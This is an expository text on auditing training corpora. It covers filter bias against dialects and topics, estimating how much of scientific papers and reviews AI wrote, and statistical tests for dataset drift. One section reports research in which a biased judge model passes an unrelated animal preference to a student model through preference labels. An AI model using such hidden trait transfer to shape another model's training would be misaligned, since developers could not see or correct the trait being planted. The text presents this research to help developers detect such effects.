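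A fairly small sample can reveal a large imbalance. In the example above, the rare kind made up 1% of the documents offered, 0.67% of those kept and 3.9% of those rejected. Random samples of 300 kept and 300 rejected documents would contain about 2 and 12 rare ones, respectively, which is usually enough to detect the difference. In C4, pages labeled as African American English were about seven times as common among the rejected pages as among those kept.

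Comparing the accepted data with all the data offered can also show which step caused a change. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) labeled web pages by topic and quality before filtering, so they could follow each topic through the process. They found that a standard rule against garbled text, which rejects pages with too few alphabetic characters, also rejected pages full of formulas. They lowered its threshold from 80% to 26%, loosened or dropped seven other rules, and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage. The revised rules kept 87% of the pages, whereas the original ones would have kept 33%. Not all of the extra pages were good, and the next filter cut the total from 34.2 billion to 23.2 billion pages.

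Li and colleagues measured how varied a corpus was by the entropy of its mix of 26 broad topics, $H = -\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$. Entropy is highest when all topics are equally common, and $2^H$ is the number of equally common topics that would be just as varied. That number was 22 for Common Crawl, 13 for FineWeb-Edu and about 20 for their own corpus. Their corpus lost about 0.13 bits of entropy over the whole process, about two-thirds of it at the step that dropped pages with low scores for knowledge and usefulness.

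Like recall, entropy barely changes when a rare kind of text vanishes. Losing a topic that makes up 0.1% of the corpus lowers entropy by less than 0.01 bits. A count by topic also won't reveal the loss of a dialect, because people write about every topic in every dialect. The developer has to measure removal rates separately for each trait that matters.

Filters don't always remove rare topics at the highest rate. When Li and colleagues removed badly written or incoherent pages, they lost a larger-than-average share of adult content, online communities, games and reference pages, but hardly any pages on religion or clothing, which were also rare.

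### When the judge has a bias

Developers also use AI judges to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The two answers, with one marked as better, are called a preference pair. Training on such pairs makes a model more likely to write answers like the better one.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a bias by labelling answers unrelated to it. A student model with no special instructions continued lists of numbers, writing five continuations for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model, instructed that it loved a particular animal. Its internal probabilities determined which continuations were labelled best and worst.

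They then trained the student on these pairs and asked it 50 multiple-choice questions about its favorite animal. For comparison, they trained one student on labels from an unbiased judge, and another on the biased judge's pairs with the labels reversed. The table shows how often each student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the unbiased judge's student did. If the labels had no effect, this should be about 50%.

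| Judge's animal | Trained on the judge's labels | Trained on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

The bias clearly passed to the student for cats and lions, but not for pandas. These percentages show how consistent the effect was, not how large. The judge also chose which two of the five lists formed each pair, so it influenced the data through that choice as well as through its labels. Still, reversing the labels on the same pairs reversed the effect for cats and lions, which is good evidence that the labels mattered.

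After a second round of labeling and training, the gap between the normal and reversed students grew by about 40% to 65% when training used only one answer from each pair, but shrank for all three animals when it used both answers.

The evidence is much weaker for judges that state their choice in writing, as most AI judges do. When the same judge had to name the better list, the student trained on its labels usually liked the animal less than the student trained on reversed labels did. A judge whose bias came from earlier training passed on a preference for lions fairly consistently, but not a preference for cats. The student and judge were also copies of the same fairly small model, which probably made the effect easier to produce. The experiment shows that labels can carry an unrelated bias, but not that ordinary AI judges often pass one on.

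Researchers have also shown that training on a chosen subset of genuine preference pairs can instill a trait in a model, so checking that every pair is genuine and correctly labeled is not enough. As with web pages, the developer should keep a random sample of the pairs left out and compare it with the selected pairs.

### Asking a second judge

A second judge can expose a bias specific to the first. The developer has both judges label the same random sample, then looks for groups of documents or answers on which they disagree unusually often. The second judge should come from a different developer and be trained on different data, since a copy of the first will probably make the same mistakes.

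Even judges from different companies can share a bias. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three AI safety judges from organizations on three continents. All three flagged sentences mentioning transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people. The comparison covered only sentences that at least one of four other filters had already flagged, so the rates don't apply to ordinary text. The sentences about the two groups may also have differed in other ways. But if the judges were wrong, comparing them with each other would not have revealed it.

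People therefore need to read some cases where the judges agree, as well as those where they differ. In a sample of 500 sentences, Stranisci and colleagues found that two student readers would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the general error rate, because the sample deliberately included many cases where the automated systems disagreed. The readers also disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions.

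Another useful test is to change only a trait that shouldn't affect the decision. A developer can have a model rewrite documents in another dialect or style, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did, and count how many of the filter's decisions change. For preference labels, the judge can compare two answers that differ only in a trait such as a mention of cats. Both tests require someone to name the trait first. Comparing two judges' choices between lists of random numbers reveals little, because there is no right answer.

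### When unequal removal is justified

Much of the web is spam, garbled text and duplicated pages, and there is good evidence that removing it produces better models. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that, among models trained on 172 billion tokens of web text, those trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight standard tasks than those trained on a random selection. In one experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues, filtering a second time raised accuracy on test questions from 50.1% to 53.8%. They found that such filters work mainly by removing bad text, and that the remaining text didn't necessarily resemble the trusted collection more closely.

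The strictest filter isn't always the best. The model that Li and colleagues trained on their more varied corpus averaged 48.1% across ten tests, compared with 44.3% for a model trained on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu.

The benefit of filtering may also depend on how much computing power is available. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with most of the filters, but large models trained for long enough predicted text best when they learned from the unfiltered sample. The researchers estimate that reaching this point with a full collection of 240 trillion tokens would take about 2,000 times the computing power of the largest training runs they cite, so most developers have good reason to filter for now.

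A filter can fairly remove a larger share of one group than another if the first group contains more of what the filter is meant to remove. In the worked example, the filter removed 10% of common documents and 40% of rare ones. A perfect filter would do the same if 10% of the common documents and 40% of the rare ones were spam. But if only 10% of each kind were spam, the filter must have removed at least a third of the good rare documents. The developer can tell these cases apart by having people read random samples of the kept and rejected documents of each kind, then estimating how many good ones the filter removed.

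By this test, the C4 blocklist was partly justified. Dodge and colleagues read samples of pages that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian" and found that most were offensive or sexual, the kind of page the list was meant to remove. But 36% of the "gay" pages and 22% of the "lesbian" pages were neither. Deas and colleagues found that the blocklist reduced the proportion of offensive and stereotyped text in the dialect, although readers still judged about 29% of what remained to be inappropriate for a model to write.

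Whether a loss is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the corpus. A developer building a mathematics tutor can reasonably drop nearly all song lyrics, while someone building a general assistant has less reason to. Safety can also justify losing some good documents, as when a filter for dangerous instructions removes some ordinary chemistry texts.

If the loss isn't justified, the developer can use a different threshold for the affected group, as Li and colleagues did for mathematics. Repeating the surviving documents is easier but less effective. In the worked example, using each rare document 1.5 times would restore the original share but not the lost variety. In C4, sentences that leave out a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most common feature of African American English before blocklist filtering but much rarer afterwards. Repeating the remaining pages would keep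 that imbalance.

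## Scientific papers: estimating how much text AI wrote without sorting documents

A developer who collects text from websites or journals rarely knows how much of it AI wrote. The share matters because model collapse gets worse as synthetic text replaces real text. Judging documents one at a time is unreliable, since a smooth paragraph could come from a person or a model. But researchers have estimated the share across whole collections of scientific papers and peer reviews without deciding who wrote any particular document.

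### Conference reviews after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In peer reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, "meticulous" was about 35 times as common as before and "commendable" about 10 times. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used changes like these to estimate how much of the text AI had written or substantially rewritten.

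The simplest version of the method uses one word. Suppose the word appears in a share $p$ of human abstracts and a share $q$ of AI abstracts. If AI wrote a fraction $a$ of the corpus, the word's overall rate is

$$f = (1-a)p + aq, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{f-p}{q-p}$$

If the word appears in 1% of human abstracts, 5% of AI abstracts and 1.6% of the corpus, then the estimate of $a$ is 0.6/4, or 15%. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of $a$ that makes the observed count most probable.

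The word is still little help in judging any single abstract. Out of 10,000 abstracts, 160 contain it, and about 75 of those come from AI and 85 from people. A detector that used only this word and labeled an abstract as AI only when that was more likely than not would label none of them as AI, so counting its labels would give an AI share of 0%.

The estimate needs a large corpus. With 10,000 abstracts, chance variation gives a 95% range of about 9% to 21%, which narrows to 14.4% to 15.6% with a million abstracts.

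Using many words makes better use of the same text. Liang and colleagues worked with adjectives, leaving out technical terms, and took the sentence as their unit. For each sentence $x_i$, they calculated the probability of its adjectives in human reviews, $P(x_i)$, and in AI reviews, $Q(x_i)$. They then chose the fraction $a$ that maximizes

$$\sum_i \log\big((1-a)P(x_i) + aQ(x_i)\big)$$

At the maximum, $a$ equals the average probability that a sentence came from AI. In the one-word example, that probability is 47% for the 160 abstracts with the word and 14.5% for the rest, and the overall average is 15%. Uncertain cases therefore count in proportion to their probability, whereas a detector labels each one as AI or not.

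The human rates came from about 40,000 ICLR reviews written before ChatGPT. To get the AI rates, the researchers had a language model review the papers using the conference's review instructions. The formula for $P$ and $Q$ treats the adjectives in a sentence as independent, which isn't quite true, so they tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews with known proportions. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportion at all three conferences tested. On ICLR reviews, the largest error was 1.8 points, compared with 6.2 for the best detector that classifies texts individually.

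| Conference | Estimate before ChatGPT | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% |

The true share before ChatGPT was presumably close to zero, so the middle column roughly shows the method's error. Reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no significant rise.

These figures exclude most light editing. When ChatGPT only corrected typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimate barely changed. When it expanded a reviewer's outline into full sentences, the method counted the result as AI text. Some of the 10.6% may therefore express a reviewer's own opinions in a model's words.

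The estimated share of AI-written text was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in reviews that closely resembled others of the same paper. The second pattern is consistent with AI making reviews less varied, although reviewers with little to say may have been more likely to use it.

### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

The weak point of the mixture method is its sample of AI text, because nobody knows exactly which models authors use or what they ask the models to do. If the abstracts authors actually produce with AI contained the example word 3% of the time instead of 5%, the same corpus would imply an AI share of 30% instead of 15%. A larger corpus would not correct this error. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) note that two earlier studies of computer-science abstracts from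 early 2024 estimated AI shares of 35% and 18%, and attribute the gap to the choice of prompts and models.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, found a way to do without AI samples. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths in the pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 contained each word, then projected each word's rate forward:

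$$\text{expected}_{2024} = r_{2022} + 2\max(r_{2022} - r_{2021},\, 0)$$

Here $r$ is the share of a year's abstracts that contain the word. If a word was becoming less common, the formula holds its share at the 2022 level, which keeps the calculated excess small.

In 2024, the word "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If AI caused the whole excess, it must have altered at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "potential", and others would have contained it anyway. In the notation of the mixture formula, the excess is

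$$f - p = a(q-p) \le a$$

For a rare word, this lower bound can be far below the true share. In the one-word example, the bound is 0.6% and the true share is 15%.

Kobak and colleagues raised the lower bound by grouping words and counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 less common words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. Both figures are lower bounds, so their close agreement doesn't show that the true share was near 13.5%.

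The researchers repeated the calculation for earlier years to see whether such jumps were normal. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point. The pandemic produced large excesses, but almost all were in subject words, such as "lockdown". In 2024, the excesses were mostly in style words, such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected. The researchers had sorted the words into subject and style without seeing which year each came from. This sorting is essential because the calculation detects any sudden change in vocabulary but doesn't identify the cause.

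### Newer estimates

In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) searched the full text of papers from all fields and estimated that about 12% of those published in 2024 showed signs of AI help. As a simple check that would also suit a training corpus, Gray ran the same search for "red", "blue" and "yellow", words there is no obvious reason to expect AI to overuse. If the database had merely started indexing more text, these words would also have become more common, but papers with at least two of them were almost exactly as common as projected.

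*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture model to estimate that AI wrote 23% of the text in computer-science abstracts in September 2024 and 9% of the text in abstracts in Nature journals.

Holzwarth and colleagues then improved the excess-word method. An abstract that would have contained a word anyway can't add to the excess, so they divided the excess by the share of abstracts expected not to contain the word:

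$$a \ge \frac{f-p}{1-p}$$

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. AI could have added the word only to the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain it, so the 17-point excess implies that at least 17/67, or 25%, of abstracts were AI-assisted. The researchers also used sets of words large enough that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one, which brings the lower bound close to the actual share.

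| Texts | Period | Share with AI help | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | at least 13.5% | Kobak and colleagues |
| Full papers, all fields | 2024 | about 12% | Gray |
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Full biomedical papers | 2024 | 52% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Full biomedical papers | 2025 | 77% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues |

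The 89% is the share of papers in which AI changed any part enough to leave a marker word, so it doesn't measure how much of the text AI wrote. A long paper offers more opportunities for such a change than a short abstract. Holzwarth and colleagues also compared 255-word passages from the same month, and estimated 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The 89% also includes papers in which AI only polished the author's English.

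Other evidence makes a high figure plausible. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing. But Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that only 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model. A developer who relied on such statements to label AI text would miss most of it.

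The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated papers and recovered the true share of AI text to within two percentage points, but in that test the estimator had accurate rates for human word use. For real papers from 2025, those rates are projected from 2018 to 2022 data.

A small error in the projection can greatly change the estimated AI share. To compare countries, the researchers used a fixed set of 251 words. At least one of them appeared in 91% of British papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, which gave an estimated AI share of 28%. That estimate implies a projected human rate of about 93%, and if the correct rate were 94%, the share would be about 17%. For South Korea, where the rate rose from 72% to 96%, an error of one point would hardly change the estimate of 85%.

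### When the vocabulary or the reference changes

Both methods assume that human writing would have continued its earlier trends. If people pick up words from AI, their own writing starts to look like AI text. Suppose the human rate of the example word rises from 1% to 1.4%. With a corpus rate of 1.6%, the AI share is then only 5.6%, but a developer using the old human rate would still calculate 15%. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have begun to use such words in speech. They expect this effect to be smaller and slower than that of direct AI editing. That assumption seems reasonable for the first few years but becomes less reliable over time.

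People can also avoid words that have become known as signs of AI. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked word frequencies in 1.3 million abstracts of scientific preprints. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, soon after researchers publicly linked such words to ChatGPT, while "significant" kept rising. Another group attributed the decline to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Geng and Trotta reply that the model came out in May and could only have affected later abstracts.

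Whatever the cause, assuming a fixed word rate for AI text would make the estimate wrong. If authors edit out the example word until it appears in 3% of AI-assisted abstracts, it will appear in 1.3% of all abstracts in a corpus with an AI share of 15%. Using the old figure of 5% would give an AI share of 7.5%, and AI use would appear to have halved.

Geng and Trotta recommend tracking common words, including "is" and "are", which have become less frequent because AI tends to avoid them. An author can easily delete "delve" but is unlikely to notice that "is" appears slightly less often than usual.

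New models also bring new habits, such as the goblins. Kobak and colleagues drew their list of 379 style words from abstracts published in 2024, and Holzwarth and colleagues used the same list for 2025. If a later model favors other words, an old list will underestimate how much text that model wrote. The developer can repeat the search across the whole vocabulary each year, using the same reference set from before ChatGPT.

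Replacing that reference set with more recent text would introduce a different error. If AI wrote a fraction $c$ of the reference set, and used the word there at the same rate as in the new corpus, the mixture formula gives

$$a_{\text{estimated}} = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

If the true share is 15% and the reference set is 10% AI text, the estimate is 5.6%. A developer who used the previous year's data as the reference each time would see only the latest increase. The same mistake hides slow drift on a control chart.

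Text from before November 2022 avoids almost all of this contamination, but it becomes dated. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that 13% of some 72,000 words in scientific papers had changed significantly in frequency. Some of these changes reflected subject matter, as "embedding" became less common and "prompt" more common. To identify the changes due to style, the study compared older papers with AI paraphrases of them, which kept the subject the same.

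No amount of data can settle what human writing would look like today if AI had never arrived. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) quotes a paper that makes this point about its own estimate that more than half of recent astronomy papers had AI help. With hundreds of thousands of papers, the observed word rates are almost exact, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from projecting what those rates would have been without AI. When monitoring a corpus, it is therefore sensible to report a range of estimates from several projections, and to check each projection on years before 2022, when the share of AI-written text was close to zero.

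### SynthSentry and the value of a separate clean pool

Word lists are only one way to compare a corpus with older text. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a corpus on three general properties that AI text tends to change. The first is lexical diversity, based on the type-token ratio described earlier. The second is how quickly frequency falls from the most common phrases to the rarest, since AI text tends to lose rare phrases. The third is how much three small language models differ in their predictability scores for the text. These scores usually differ less for AI text than for human writing.

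The method combines the three measurements, $f$, into one score:

$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ contains the averages for clean text, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the measurements normally vary and how they vary together. The score, called the Mahalanobis distance, is large when the measurements are unusual for clean text. Unlike the mixture formula, it doesn't estimate how much of the corpus AI wrote.

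The evidence that the score works is thin. Myakala and colleagues built 36 corpora of 20 documents each from eight clean sentences and six repetitive templates that stood in for AI text. The score ranked the corpora by how much template text they contained with a correlation of 0.93, but lexical diversity alone did better, at 0.97. The templates were so repetitive that measuring diversity easily picked them out, and fluent AI text would be a harder test. Other experiments used text from small language models, but none used text from models trained on earlier models' output, so the results don't show whether the score can detect model collapse. The researchers also didn't compare the score with existing AI detectors.

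Their most useful result concerns the alarm threshold. They estimated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from 15 clean documents in each of six domains, and at first set the threshold from the scores of those same documents, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. On new clean documents, the rate was 21% for encyclopedic, legal and clinical text. With a 1% target, it was still 18% to 21% in those domains.

They then kept the measurements and formula the same but set the threshold using a separate pool of 100 clean documents. This brought the false-alarm rate close to the target in all six domains, to 4–7% for the 5% target and 0–2% for the 1% target. The rate fell in every domain except news, where it rose from zero to about 6% and 2%, respectively.

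The first threshold was too low partly because the averages had been fitted to those 15 documents, which made the documents look more typical than new ones would. For three normally distributed measurements and an ordinary estimate of $\Sigma$, the average squared score is 2.8 for the 15 fitted documents and about 4.5 for new ones. Myakala and colleagues used a modified estimate of $\Sigma$ that is more stable in small samples, so their figures would differ.

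Fifteen documents are also too few to locate a threshold that only 5% of clean text should exceed. If a developer has scores from $m$ clean documents that played no part in the fit, the chance that a new document of the same kind scores higher than all of them is

$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

With 15 documents, even a threshold set at the highest score gives a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 documents and reaching 1% takes at least 99, so a pool of 100 is barely enough for 1%. These limits apply to any score, including the distances and classifiers that developers use to compare two datasets.

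The test of the thresholds was also small, with 90 clean documents per domain. Four false alarms in 90 are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 11%. The documents came from templates in every domain except source code, and the researchers replaced the three language models with a simpler calculation based on short word sequences to save computing time. Still, the drop from 19 false alarms in 90 to four is too large to explain by chance, and the statistical reasons for it would hold for real documents.

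A developer who wants reliable thresholds therefore needs two sets of clean text for each kind of document, one to describe what is normal and the other to set the alarm. Both should date from before November 2022, and for some kinds, such as a company's internal records, there may not be enough text that old. The clean text must also include writing by people who write simply or repetitively without AI. Myakala and colleagues didn't test writing by non-native English speakers or plain-language material. If the clean text leaves such writing out, the developer may mistake it for AI text and remove it, making an already rare kind of text rarer.

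## Comparing two datasets: has anything changed, and what

A two-sample test checks whether a sample from an old dataset and a sample from a new one could have come from the same distribution. It is more general than control charts and word counts, which track properties that someone has chosen.

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, measured how well such tests work by altering image collections by known amounts. The collections were handwritten digits and small color photographs, each with ten classes. Most alterations changed the pictures themselves, for example by adding noise or rotating them. Another removed 10%, 50% or all of the pictures in one class. Each test received between 10 and 10,000 pictures from the altered set and had a false-alarm rate of 5%.

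A picture contains hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and with so many numbers, chance differences can hide real ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore tried several ways of reducing each picture to a few numbers before testing. The table shows how often some of these methods detected the alterations.

| What the test compared | 100 pictures | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities from an existing classifier, one at a time | 47% | 70% | 79% |
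| Output of an untrained neural network, all numbers together | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method used a classifier already trained on the old pictures. It compared the probabilities the classifier gave each of the ten classes on the old set with those it gave on the new set.

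Removing pictures from one class was among the hardest changes to detect. The best method found it only 40% of the time with 1,000 pictures and 70% with 10,000. The class made up about a tenth of the pictures, so someone who knew to count that class would need about 30 pictures to detect its complete removal, 210 if half of it were missing, and 6,500 if a tenth were missing.

These experiments date from 2018, and the method that performed best needs a classifier with suitable classes, which most text corpora lack. Later work on text mostly uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and similar texts get similar lists.

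### Testing one feature at a time

The simplest approach is to measure several features of every document, such as its length or each number in its embedding, and test each feature separately. The usual test for numerical features is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every value $z$, it compares the shares of old and new documents whose feature value is at or below $z$. The test statistic is the largest gap between these shares. *You've Changed* (2025) uses this test on linguistic features of generated text to tell language models apart.

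With $n$ old documents, $m$ new ones and $K$ features, the Bonferroni correction gives an alarm when any feature's gap exceeds approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2K}{\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the overall false-alarm rate. With 1,000 documents from each dataset and a rate of 5%, the gap must exceed 6.1 percentage points for a single feature, or 9.1 points for 100 features.

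Testing features separately can miss a change in how they combine. If long answers used to be formal and short ones casual, and the new data reverse this, the distributions of length and formality may each stay the same. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues found that separate tests performed about as well as joint ones.

### Comparing pairs of documents

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, tests all the features together. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between two datasets in the average value of any function from a chosen family. In practice, it can be calculated from the similarities between pairs of documents:

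$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{\text{old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$$

The kernel $k$ scores how similar two documents are. The first two terms are the average similarity between different documents within each sample, and the last uses the average similarity between an old document and a new one. If the two distributions are the same, the result should be close to zero.

A common kernel for embeddings is $k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma}$, which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. Rabanser and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the combined samples.

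Suppose five old replies from an assistant all end plainly. Of five new replies, one ends plainly and four end with an offer of more help. The kernel is 1 if two replies have the same kind of ending and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 1 within the old sample, 0.6 within the new sample and 0.2 between them, so the squared MMD is $1 + 0.6 - 2 \times 0.2 = 1.2$.

A permutation test shows whether 1.2 is unusually large. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the ten replies into two groups of five is equally likely. There are 252 ways to do this:

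| Plain endings in the two groups | Ways to divide the replies | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 12 | 1.20 |
| 4 and 2 | 120 | 0.12 |
| 3 and 3 | 120 | −0.24 |

Twelve of the 252 divisions (4.8%) give a value of 1.2 or more, so the test raises an alarm at the 5% level. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that this method controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size.

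Larger samples can be divided in too many ways to list, so the developer shuffles the labels at random, perhaps 999 times, and recalculates the MMD each time. The developer raises an alarm if the real value is among the highest 5% of all 1,000 values. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that random shuffling is also valid in small samples, and that with enough shuffles it has almost the same power as using every possible division.

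The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used MMD to check whether companies selling access to Meta's Llama models were running the versions Meta had released. Their kernel counted the positions at which two responses to the same prompt had the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or watermarked. A kernel that recognizes only identical responses is less useful, because long responses are rarely identical.

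Gao and colleagues tested 31 services in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's release. A developer who buys synthetic data from such a service could use the same test to check whether its model has changed.

### Training a classifier to tell old from new

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a method that learns which features to compare. The developer takes equal numbers of old and new documents, labels them by dataset, shuffles them and splits them into two parts. The developer then trains a classifier on one part to predict the labels and tests it on the other. If the datasets have the same distribution, the classifier should be right about half the time.

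With $n$ test documents, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1.645}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

or 52.6% with 1,000 test documents. Near-duplicates have to stay in the same part, or the classifier can score above chance by recognizing documents it has already seen.

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, two corpora built from the same web archive with similar filters. The model identified the source of 88% of the texts, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples from both corpora averaged 63%.

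Much of the difference was formatting. Removing line breaks, list markers and similar features reduced accuracy from 87% to 72%. In another experiment, an AI model rewrote both datasets, keeping the content but avoiding unnecessary formatting, and accuracy fell to 66%. A developer who gets an alarm can also standardize the formatting and repeat the test, since the cause may just be a new program for extracting text from web pages.

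The datasets also differed in ways that affected the models trained on them. A model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 39.2 on FineWeb, compared with 34.4 for one trained on FineWeb itself.

### Choosing a test for text

No test is best for every kind of change. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test that finds each old document's nearest neighbor in the combined data and counts how often that neighbor is also old. If the datasets have separated, this happens more often than it would by chance. On simulated data, MMD and a standard test for a difference in averages worked best when the average changed, while the nearest-neighbor test worked best when the spread changed.

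With moderate sample sizes, most of the tests detected the difference between scientific abstracts written by people and those written by GPT-4. But the formula Zakharov and colleagues used to set their new test's alarm threshold gave the wrong false-alarm rate on real text embeddings, which they corrected by shuffling the labels. Their test also handled larger samples than MMD, whose computation grows with the square of the sample size.

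The choice of embedding can matter as much as the test. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) grouped documents into clusters by their embeddings and measured how the clusters' shares changed. Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method, responded poorly to changes in the mix of documents, but those from two OpenAI models responded well. Using more than about ten clusters brought little improvement. However, the changes involved broad categories, such as science and religion in online discussions. With only ten clusters, a change in how often a rare disease appears could easily go unnoticed.

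### Why general tests miss rare kinds

Suppose a kind of document makes up 0.1% of the old dataset and 0.05% of the new one, and nothing else has changed. The best possible classifier would label these documents as old and all others as new. It would be right 50.025% of the time, because it would be guessing on nearly every document.

The table compares the sample sizes needed to detect such a fall with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The figures for counting assume that the old rate is known and that the rare kind is recognized without error. The classifier figures come from Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula and exclude the documents needed to train the classifier.

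| Old share | New share | Counting that kind | Accuracy of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 180 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 20,000 | 25 million |

When a kind of document is a tenth as common, detecting it by counting takes ten times as many documents, but detecting it with the classifier test takes a hundred times as many. MMD also takes a hundred times as many, because if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new data comes from a different distribution, the squared MMD is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, while its chance variation shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size.

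Tests designed for small subgroups can do better than maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) studies how to detect unusual cells in a sample when examples of both normal and unusual cells are available. With strong or moderate signals, quadrupling the sample let MMD detect a contamination half as large, while a test based on estimated density ratios could detect one about a quarter as large. MMD worked better with small samples and weak signals.

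*Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) proposes a version of higher criticism, a method that tests for an excess of extreme values instead of a change in the average. This test suits a numerical score that rises in only a small fraction of documents.

A developer can also make better use of the classifier by counting only the documents that it confidently assigns to the old dataset, which comes close to counting the rare kind directly. But the classifier first has to learn to recognize that kind, and 10,000 training documents from each dataset would include only about ten examples from the old dataset and five from the new one.

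Losing rare kinds can also make a dataset less varied, and MMD can miss that too. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) found that MMD performed poorly when two simulated distributions had the same average but differed slightly in spread. If the new data are less varied, new documents resemble one another more than they resemble old ones, which raises the MMD, but old documents resemble one another less than they resemble new ones, which lowers it. Because these effects partly cancel, the developer should look at the average similarity within each dataset as well as the MMD.

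### How large is the difference?

With a large enough sample, a classifier test detects trivial differences, just as a simple count does. On a million documents, 50.1% accuracy is statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues found that in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The probability of such a large difference by chance was about 3 in 10 billion, but the difference did no apparent harm to the digit classifier.

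A developer should therefore report an effect size, which measures how large a difference is, along with the test result. Classifier accuracy is easy to understand on its own, but an MMD value needs something to compare it with. For example, Gao and colleagues compared each Llama service's distance from Meta's release with the distances between different language models. Some services were further from the release than a different model would have been.

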